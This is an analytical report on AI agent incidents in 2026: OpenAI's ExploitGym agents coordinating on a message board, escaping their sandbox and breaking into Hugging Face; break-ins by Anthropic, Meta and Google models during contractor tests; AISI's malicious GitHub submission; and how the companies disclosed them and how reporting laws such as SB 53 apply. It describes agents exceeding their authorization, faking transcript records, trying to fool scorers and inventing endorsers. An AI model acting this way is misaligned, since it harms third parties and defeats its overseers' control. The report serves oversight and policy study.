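OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it found its link to the break-in and told the public a day later. California's SB 53 did not cover the break-in, so that law did not require OpenAI to disclose its role. But Hugging Face already had the name of an OpenAI server, so the connection would probably have come out anyway.

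OpenAI's first account of the incident gave little detail. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asking for far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". On 29 July, Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report on the attack with the seven bullet points OpenAI had published alongside it, though OpenAI had contributed to the longer report.

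OpenAI itself also corrected or added to some of its early statements. On 21 July it described the main model as "pre-release", which readers naturally took to mean an upcoming product. A week later it said the model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release. It first described the package server's flaws only in outline, then added that agents had used the exposed credentials of four accounts on other services. If OpenAI had waited until it was sure of everything, it would have warned other defenders much later.

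The August technical report is far better than the first account. Its 38 pages include a minute-by-minute timeline, the 27 June advice and a list of the controls that failed. OpenAI published much more than its plan required. The plan committed it only to the reports that the law requires, so OpenAI could have said almost nothing about the incident and still followed the plan.

### Why nobody connected the signals

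At least two groups at OpenAI learned about the message board between late May and 5 July, but the leaders in charge on 5 July didn't understand what it was. OpenAI's main explanation is that the people who knew about it didn't pass the information on. Better communication would have helped, but the responders of 27 June knew about the message board and still saw no need to stop the run, because they had no reason to regard it as dangerous.

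OpenAI's second explanation seems more important. The company says in the technical report that agents' behaviour does not "always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It also had separate plans for safety and security incidents. If an agent posts notes on a server, a researcher might class it as a flaw in training, while a security engineer might look for an outside attacker, find a test run instead, and close the case. OpenAI treated the events of 5 July as a security incident. It has not said whether anyone opened the AI safety plan before 20 July.

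The third reason is that OpenAI watched its research models less closely than its products. It already used monitors that read models' chains of thought on most of its internal coding agents and many of its large training runs, but not on these evaluations. The agents made little effort to hide their intentions in their reasoning. While preparing to attack, one wrote that its action was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, but it continued because of its goal.

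OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it improved the monitors using what it learned from this attack, which weakens the claim. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI had received one two weeks before the break-in.

The company had also removed the safeguards it puts around released models. It had a sound reason to remove refusals, because a model that refuses to attack software can't be tested on how well it does so. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which doesn't change test scores, and it doesn't clearly apply to instructions about staying within bounds. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents taking ExploitGym were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they had ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI calls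 some of these experiments preliminary, and it has not said whether the agents would score as well under those conditions.

The test pushed agents towards cheating. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that as many as 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken in the intended way. OpenAI gave some agents enormous amounts of computing time and no approved way to give up. A safety review of the test beforehand might have spotted that combination, but OpenAI designed its published frameworks mainly to assess models, and this danger came partly from the test.

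### A model outside the framework

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework may not have covered the research model, because it applies to internal models only in some cases where they get around oversight. The agents did get around oversight, but OpenAI could reply that it was only testing the model, which is arguably different from using it. The framework did cover GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, but METR found that this model powered only about 5% of the agents in the attack.

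The Preparedness Framework is also open to interpretation, because its rule on safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour depends on whether the model is used at large scale inside the company. OpenAI says that only a small number of staff used the research model, but the company launched tens of thousands of agents across its experiments, which makes the deployment very large if it is measured by agents instead of staff. The number of agents is a better measure of the danger, since agents can cause harm without a person directing them.

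These limits on scope explain why nobody had to produce a safety case for the model before the tests, but not why the response was slow. OpenAI describes its AI Safety Incident Response Plan as having a "broad scope", and nothing in the summary restricts it to released models. The governance framework defines loss of control to include a model "evading the controls of a model developer", which fits what staff saw in May. A responder who had looked up that definition on 27 June would have had grounds to escalate.

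Even if a company assesses a model thoroughly before release, its worst accident can happen earlier, when the model is new, staff know least about it, and many safeguards are off.

### What METR and Redwood could check

OpenAI let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour during its own investigation, which was one of the better parts of its response. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at its offices between late July and mid-August. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They counted about 1,200 agents that had communicated on the board, roughly 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face.

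OpenAI's first dataset held only about 285 transcripts. When the researchers pointed out its gaps, the company invited them back twice and supplied far more. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

METR's findings support OpenAI's account of which models were involved and when the break-in happened. A transcript from 26 June also shows that the message board already existed and that an agent described it in its reasoning. This evidence was available a day before on-call staff advised against stopping.

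The researchers disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive. On 21 July OpenAI had said the agents wanted to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR found that, within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had not earned, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not make that check, and the agents could have just submitted the answers. OpenAI's shorter August account largely matches METR's.

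If a security team watching for the next incident expects agents to steal answers, it might protect the answers but miss agents that already have them and want to hide how they got them.

METR could not check OpenAI's response. The company set the period for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR said that the report notes any important removal. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word for what the internal team did in May, why on-call staff let the run continue, and who approved the restart. An accident investigator such as the NTSB, which examined the response to the Exxon Valdez spill, would have chosen its own questions.

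METR acknowledged other weaknesses. The three researchers could not read a thousand very long transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also faked small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts. The researchers also acknowledged being under pressure because a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting them in. They stood by their conclusions, but a company that volunteers for scrutiny will always have some influence over it.

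### Would an earlier response have prevented the break-in?

OpenAI conceded much more in its shorter account of the incident than in the technical report it published the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter account, it wrote that they "should have", and that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings "also contributed to this incident". With the second wording, OpenAI accepted that staff ought to have acted and that their failure to do so helped cause the harm.

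Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have been enough by itself. Agents in other runs used the same server, and after OpenAI replaced it, agents found a new way out within hours of the restart. An early halt would have helped mainly by making someone senior ask what the agents were doing.

The restart on 7 July looks like the better opportunity. By then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over a server that was supposed to help confine them. Nearly two weeks later it blocked ExploitGym, cut off outgoing traffic from its research test environments and blocked their access to the package server, all within about a day. None of those steps required knowing about Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have taken them on 5 July. They would have held up legitimate research, and in early July the danger looked smaller than it does now. But OpenAI could also have taken the milder step of keeping only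 ExploitGym paused until someone had explained why its agents were leaving each other messages.

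## Other AI incidents of 2026 and how they were handled

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July led other organisations to check their own records. By October, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had each reported that AI agents had acted against real companies or people during tests. OpenAI had also found that one of its agents had broken into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Outsiders can compare the dates of these responses, but they can't check most of the responses against a written plan because the plans are private.

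### Who knew what, and when

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When the developer or tester knew | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |
| Anthropic, three organisations | April onwards | Anthropic, in a review of old runs | 24 July | 27 July, with one not yet reached | 30 July |
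| Anthropic, fourth break-in | January | Anthropic, while collecting files for METR | August or September | Date unknown | September |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic, in a wider review | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Meta, one company | Unknown | Unknown | Late July, if not before | Unknown | 5 August |
| Google, three companies | May | Unknown | Late July, if not before | Date unknown | 18 September |
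| AISI, GitHub and its users | 25–28 July | AISI's security monitoring | 28 July | GitHub before 4 August | 4 August |

The late-July dates for Meta and Google come from Irregular, a company that AI developers hire to test their models' hacking skills. Irregular says it told the developers then about a fault in its tests. Meta's row has the most gaps because Meta would not give further details of what its model did (WUWM, 2026). The date for public knowledge of the Medicare case is the publication date of Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

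### Searches through old logs

Where the discoverer is known, the developer usually found the incident by rereading its own records weeks or months later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one such search. Staff began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. They stopped all cyber evaluations that day and had identified three break-ins by the next day. In the most serious, the model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

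US congressman Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic on 2 September that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught these cases. Anthropic had come close to admitting this two days earlier in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which says that the company watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

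Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth break-in, from January. The company found it in August, in a set of transcripts the search had skipped, while collecting transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate. Anthropic (2026) then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. Casar had asked whether the company could confirm that the first three incidents were the only ones, and complained that he did not get a full answer. It is unclear whether Anthropic had already found the fourth when it replied to him on 24 August.

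A model used to read transcripts can miss serious incidents. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old incidents, one type missed the case that worried the company most, in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The monitor classed Mythos 5's actions as harmless because Mythos 5 had kept writing that it was in a simulation. A search that relies on a model's description of its own situation will tend to miss cases where that description was mistaken or dishonest.

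OpenAI found the Medicare break-in during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. By October the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. It was spending over $500,000 a day on the review. The review goes back only to November 2025, so anything its agents did before then may never be discovered.

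AISI is the only tester in the table that clearly caught an incident while it was happening. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a public software project on GitHub and had invented people to vouch for the code. The project's human maintainer rejected it.

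AISI responded quickly, but it was partly lucky. The unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, and the alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had built a monitor for the evaluation itself. An agent that did the same things without using Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer.

### Tests run by outside contractors

All four of Anthropic's break-ins, Meta's, Google's three and one of OpenAI's happened in tests that outside evaluators built or ran. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The developers and Irregular trace the break-ins to the same fault, which is that the models had internet access when they were meant to have none. In several cases the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and the model attacked the real company.

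Anthropic attributed the connection fault to a "misunderstanding" with its partner. A source told Sabin (*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026) that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the tests would run. Anthropic's January case and its later ones involved the same fault, and Anthropic says neither company knew about it until late July. Each company could easily have assumed that the other was reading the logs.

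The developers have described their own share of the blame differently. Meta attributed its incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Anthropic's approach is more useful for preventing a repeat, because the developer chose the contractor, supplied the model and removed the usual safeguards. Senator Blunt Rochester's office asked Meta in a letter (2026) how it authorises reduced safeguards during tests. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had kept network logs of the tests and who was responsible for reviewing them. A response plan that covers contractors should answer both questions before a test starts.

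OpenAI's plan relies on automated monitoring and employee reports to detect incidents, but these work less well when the test runs on another company's machines. Anthropic now asks any organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the network settings before every evaluation, monitor runs as they happen, and end any run that goes out of scope. It also wants prompts to give instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of describing the setup, because the description had turned out to be false.

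The use of contractors doesn't explain every incident. AISI ran its own tests and deliberately left internet access on because a human attacker would have it. It says it had accepted that risk with earlier, weaker models and was too slow to reconsider. In the Medicare case, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, a task with no obvious connection to hacking.

One advantage of sharing a contractor was that a log review at Anthropic exposed the same fault at three competitors within days. Anthropic told Irregular about the fault on 27 July, and Irregular says it told the other developers by the end of the month. If each developer had used a different tester, some might still not know about it.

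### Telling the people affected

| Incident | From event to discovery | From discovery to telling those affected | From discovery to telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 3 days at most | Within 7 days for GitHub | 7 days |
| Anthropic, three organisations | About 3 months for the earliest | 3 days for the two it reached | 6 days |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days | 11 days |
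| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | 5 to 9 days after Irregular's notice |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 54 days at most | At least 29 days | About 6 weeks |
| Google | 8 to 13 weeks, counting to Irregular's notice | Unknown | About 7 weeks after Irregular's notice |

The Medicare notice is the slowest for which both dates are known and, thanks to the Australian parliament, the best documented. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.

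The message said a model had run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patient records. It offered to brief the agency's security staff.

Services Australia was slow as well. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily inbox check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived. A phone call to a named official would probably have avoided most of that delay, but not OpenAI's earlier four-week delay.

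OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the response "was not good enough". He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that the situation was new. Novelty is a weak excuse, because three weeks before it recorded the Medicare case, OpenAI had told Hugging Face about another break-in on the day it found the link. The cases differ, since Hugging Face was already investigating an attack and the Medicare intrusion was nearly two months old. But if an agent could enter the server in June, criminals presumably still could in August.

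Wanting to get the facts right is easier to defend, because Anthropic's quick disclosure contained claims that it later had to withdraw. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models had behaved reasonably given a false belief about where they were. In September, it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. Its further tests pointed to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its targets are real. Anthropic also said in September that Claude Opus 4.7 had deleted a company's records, which it had not mentioned in the July post.

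None of this would have justified delaying notice to the victims. Victims first need to know which system to check and what the agent did there, and they don't need to know why the model did it. Kwon similarly told the hearing that it is better to inform people even with partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised to notify affected parties immediately in future.

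Anthropic was slower with smaller incidents. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while doing example tasks on random web pages. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). The nine-day delay did no harm because a spam filter had already caught the tip, but it was three times as long as Anthropic took in July, perhaps because the company was handling many minor cases at once.

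### What Anthropic stopped, and for how long

Anthropic widened its pauses as it found new kinds of incident. On 23 July it stopped all cyber evaluations. It reported on 31 August that its internal evaluations had stopped only briefly, while those run by outside partners on unreleased models had taken longer to resume. Both were running again by then under new controls, but Anthropic gave no restart dates.

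It had also paused, for several weeks, some of its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which a model trains by earning rewards. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still paused until staff could review them by hand, and others until a better version of an automatic monitor was ready.

These pauses did not cover ordinary web tasks, which also turned out to have problems. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed lesser incidents on outside websites, some belonging to federal, state and local government (Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reported that in one incident, Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's site to avoid a fee. Claude had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications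 to the State Department. In response, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

Reports differ on when Claude sent 19 of those visa forms. PJ Media gives August 2025, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026) gives August 2026. If August 2026 is correct, Anthropic had already been searching for stray agents for at least a week when Claude sent the forms, and had paused only the kinds of test in which it had found them.

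Anthropic handled its restart better than OpenAI, which resumed cyber tests in early July, two days after responders found that agents had taken over a server. Before restarting, Anthropic built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person, moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation, and set the new rules for partners. But it decided for itself when these measures were good enough. Casar had asked whether Anthropic would delay comparable training runs until METR finished its review, yet Anthropic resumed most training and all the cyber evaluations while it was still planning that review.

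The August post also says that Anthropic froze changes to its main training environments for about a month in April, although no incident had forced it to. Staff were creating environments faster than anyone could check them. Anthropic flagged over 10% for faults, such as broken tasks or tasks that rewarded cheating. Even after that, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, much as OpenAI's on-call staff had seen no need to stop the ExploitGym run on 27 June.

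### Why companies disclosed

If these organisations came forward because they felt bound by norms and plans, they should have reported incidents that nobody else was likely to discover, whereas if they feared exposure, most of their announcements should have followed a journalist's call or a leak.

Anthropic's July disclosure fits the first explanation well. The victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and Irregular learned of the fault from Anthropic. The private notice in the Medicare case also fits, though it came late, because Kwon agreed that the break-in might never have come out if OpenAI had not sent its email. Routine reporting also revealed at least one embarrassing failure. In its Risk Report of 14 August, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on some contractors' conversations for 11 months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic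 ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

Meta and Google fit the second. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reported the incident, citing unnamed sources, before Meta confirmed it on 5 August. Google confirmed its three break-ins on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. By then outsiders were also finding traces of OpenAI's agents on their own. Willison's running log of these incidents lists an attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Independent researchers uncovered the attack about four months after it happened. A week earlier, the same researchers and a colleague had reported that agents had left each other thousands of messages on public wikis. AISI's case is ambiguous. It published within a week, but the malicious code was on a public website, where somebody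 had already warned that it was malware.

The Irregular cases allow a closer comparison, since all four developers knew of the same fault by the end of July. Anthropic went public on 30 July, and OpenAI described its own case within a week. Meta confirmed its case when a reporter already had the story. Google said nothing for about seven weeks. By early August, three other Irregular customers had gone public and reporters had an obvious question to ask, so fear of exposure alone can't explain Google's silence, and neither can a norm that every developer accepted.

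According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Google notified the affected companies and authorities but saw no need for a public announcement, because its model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. Google also said that its safety checks had worked as intended (ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026)).

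That is hard to accept, since the model had already entered three companies' systems through a connection that should not have existed. Stopping in one run is also weak evidence of good behaviour. One of Anthropic's models stopped in the same way, which the company found somewhat reassuring in July. When Anthropic later reran it from points in that transcript, the model continued attacking in most of the reruns.

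Anthropic had another motive that fits neither explanation neatly. Admitting to a break-in is easier when a rival has just admitted to a worse one, and Anthropic's July post listed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's. This doesn't make the disclosure insincere, but a company that had to disclose first might have behaved differently. OpenAI did disclose first, but its part in the Hugging Face break-in would probably have come out anyway.

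Companies seem to have started disclosing incidents because exposure was likely, and continued out of a sense of obligation that was stronger at some than at others. Obligation better explains the private warnings to victims, though much of the publicity is better explained by the risk of exposure. There is little sign that written plans prompted either the warnings or the publicity. Anthropic did not mention an incident-response plan in its July and August posts, and Casar says he did not get a full answer when he asked for the company's rules on when to alert its leaders, victims and the government.

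## Which incidents must be reported to authorities

Most of the companies that disclosed incidents in 2026 could have kept quiet without breaking any law on AI incidents. California and the EU require developers to report some events, and New York will from January 2027, but the events and deadlines differ in each place.

A reporting duty has five parts: a definition of the event, a trigger that starts the clock, a deadline, a recipient for the report, and rules on how much the public learns. A weakness in any of them can make the duty useless. Suppose a developer has three days to report a "serious escape" by a model. If "serious" means that someone died, the developer can keep nearly every escape private. If the clock starts only when staff confirm the escape, a slow investigation can delay the report indefinitely. If the agency doesn't share the report, other developers whose systems have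 the same fault will not hear about it.

### California's four kinds of incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" involving models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers too small to have to publish a framework must report them too. The duty applies whether or not the developer has released the model, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

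Two of the four kinds of incident depend on the law's definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

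| Critical safety incident | Does the Hugging Face break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury | No. There were no reported injuries |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No. It was a cyberattack without human oversight, but there is no sign of damage near $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there were no reported injuries |
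| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Shortly before passing the bill, legislators limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually result in harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The law's whistleblower provisions still use a slightly wider definition, which includes a theft of weights that causes only property damage. A developer does not have to report such a theft to the state unless it also fits another reportable category.

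The developer must report an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, but it does not have to tell the victim.

These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state may pass them to legislators, the governor or the federal government, and from January 2027 it must produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information. Members of the public can also submit incidents through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional.

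### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The fourth category is the only one that doesn't require harm, so the case for reporting the break-in depends on it. It has an exception for an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the break-in as exempt because OpenAI was running a safety evaluation when its agents escaped.

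The wording is narrower than that, because "this behavior" means deceiving the developer to get around its controls or monitoring. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive its staff. The exception fits the experiment in which OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a quiz and hide it, since the deception was the purpose of that test and it would make little sense to report Astra for following the instruction.

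The exception applies to evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and those words would be redundant if it covered everything a model did during an evaluation. OpenAI could argue that a model told to hack, with its refusals switched off, will predictably attack the systems that contain it, but predicting a behaviour is different from designing a test to produce it. Some of the conduct also happened outside any evaluation, because the agents' first message board appeared during a training run in May.

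OpenAI has a better argument that the agents were not deceptive in the sense the law requires. They were mostly open about their intentions in their reasoning, and exploiting a software flaw is closer to forcing a lock than to lying. But some agents faked parts of the record, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool a scorer they expected to read their transcripts. That sounds a lot like evading monitoring, although the monitoring didn't exist. The law refers to deception used "to subvert" monitoring, which may not require the attempt to succeed.

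The last condition is that the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, but the law gives no baseline for measuring the increase. The category would be redundant if it required $1 billion in damage, so the much smaller damage to Hugging Face does not show that the condition is unmet. About 700 agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered, which is at least some evidence of what a similar group could do to a hospital or a bank. It is harder to say whether the deception itself demonstrated that danger or only accompanied it.

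Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The article doesn't give his reasoning on the deception category. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed findings, including the faked records. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is generally right, but in this incident the company's own models were the attackers.

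Snow's conclusion is defensible if it rests on the meaning of deception or of increased risk, but weak if it rests on the exception for evaluations. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The state relies on developers to decide whether something qualifies, and a developer that interprets the fourth category narrowly will rarely have anything to report.

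### The same facts under other laws

The EU's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Developers send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The initial deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of critical infrastructure, where a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough.

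Breaking into another company and taking administrator-level control of its machines looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, and the Code doesn't require anybody to have been hurt. But the law firm Latham & Watkins says the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear. Draft guidance from the European Commission will not settle the question, because it covers a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, according to another law firm, Freshfields.

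Whether an incident must be reported also depends on which model did the damage. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so OpenAI could argue that its research prototype was outside the Act. It could not easily argue this for GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that powered a small share of the agents, so it probably had to report Sol's part in the break-in. But the Commission could not yet fine developers of general-purpose models.

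New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed using California's 15-day deadline and requiring reports only of incidents that had definitely occurred. Legislators won the shorter deadline and a requirement to report whenever a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. That requirement makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by continuing to investigate.

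Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York has otherwise moved closer to California's law. The same arguments about deception would therefore probably arise there. If federal reporting rules appear, California can let a developer follow an approved federal standard even if the state then receives no report, but developers in New York must send the state the same reports at the same time, according to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation.

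Ordinary data-breach law makes the company that held the data responsible for reporting a breach, so any duty to report would have fallen on Hugging Face, not OpenAI. The duty also depends on what the intruder took. California gives a company 30 days after discovering a breach to notify residents whose unencrypted personal information was acquired. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives a company 72 hours to notify a regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The agents took private code and many credentials from Hugging Face. California's breach law probably did not apply if those credentials only let machines connect to each other, but it could have applied if they included passwords to users' online accounts.

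| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | RAISE Act, from 2027 | Data-breach law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Becoming aware of it | Determining or reasonably believing that it occurred | Discovering the breach |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | 30 days in California, 72 hours in the EU |
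| Who hears first | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority if lives are in danger | The Commission's AI Office | A new state office, or another authority if lives are in danger | People affected in California, a regulator in the EU |
| Hugging Face break-in | Not reportable, according to the state | Probably reportable for GPT-5.6 Sol | Same doubts as in California | Depends on whether the agents took personal data |

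### When a report would have been due

OpenAI told the public about the break-in a day after finding its own part in it, so no deadline in these laws would have made it disclose that sooner. A deadline could have made a difference earlier, if OpenAI's warning signs had counted as reportable incidents. The table below generously assumes that each of them did.

| If the clock had started on | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
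|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May, when staff noticed the agents' internet access | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June, when responders traced an alert to the test | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July, when OpenAI opened a security incident | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July, when OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

California's deadline would have allowed OpenAI to report the 27 June alert on 12 July, the day after the break-in began. Under a deadline of 72 hours or five days, an authority would have received reports of both that alert and the 5 July incident before the break-in.

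An earlier report might not have stopped the tests, because SB 53 doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services power to halt them. But writing the report might have helped inside OpenAI. Someone would have had to describe briefly and plainly what the agents were doing and explain why it qualified as an incident, and that person might then have asked why the tests were about to restart.

### OpenAI's request and Wiener's defence

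On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI asked for a duty to monitor models for attacks on third parties during training and evaluation, and for stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models getting round a company's internal controls.

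OpenAI asked for a duty to monitor, but the wording Engadget quotes doesn't add such attacks to the list of critical safety incidents. A developer could therefore detect a break-in through the required monitoring and still have no duty to tell the state. Hugging Face's chief executive had already called on 3 August for AI companies to be forced to disclose hacks by their agents.

Critics also questioned OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said the costs could create a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller rivals, though he added that the protections might still be needed. The moat is a limited concern while SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, since few small companies can afford to train one,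 but it would matter more if legislators lowered that threshold.

News reports described OpenAI as reversing its position. It had opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and it supported SB 53 only after he signed it. But Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* notes that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom did not name SB 53, and calls the new request a change of emphasis.

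State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED after the break-in that he still considered SB 53 strong. He said he had worked hard to write a meaningful bill that the governor would sign, and that the work was not finished. By September he was telling Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. These positions are compatible, because he was defending SB 53 as the best law he could get. His claim about SB 1047 is harder to assess because the bill was never applied.

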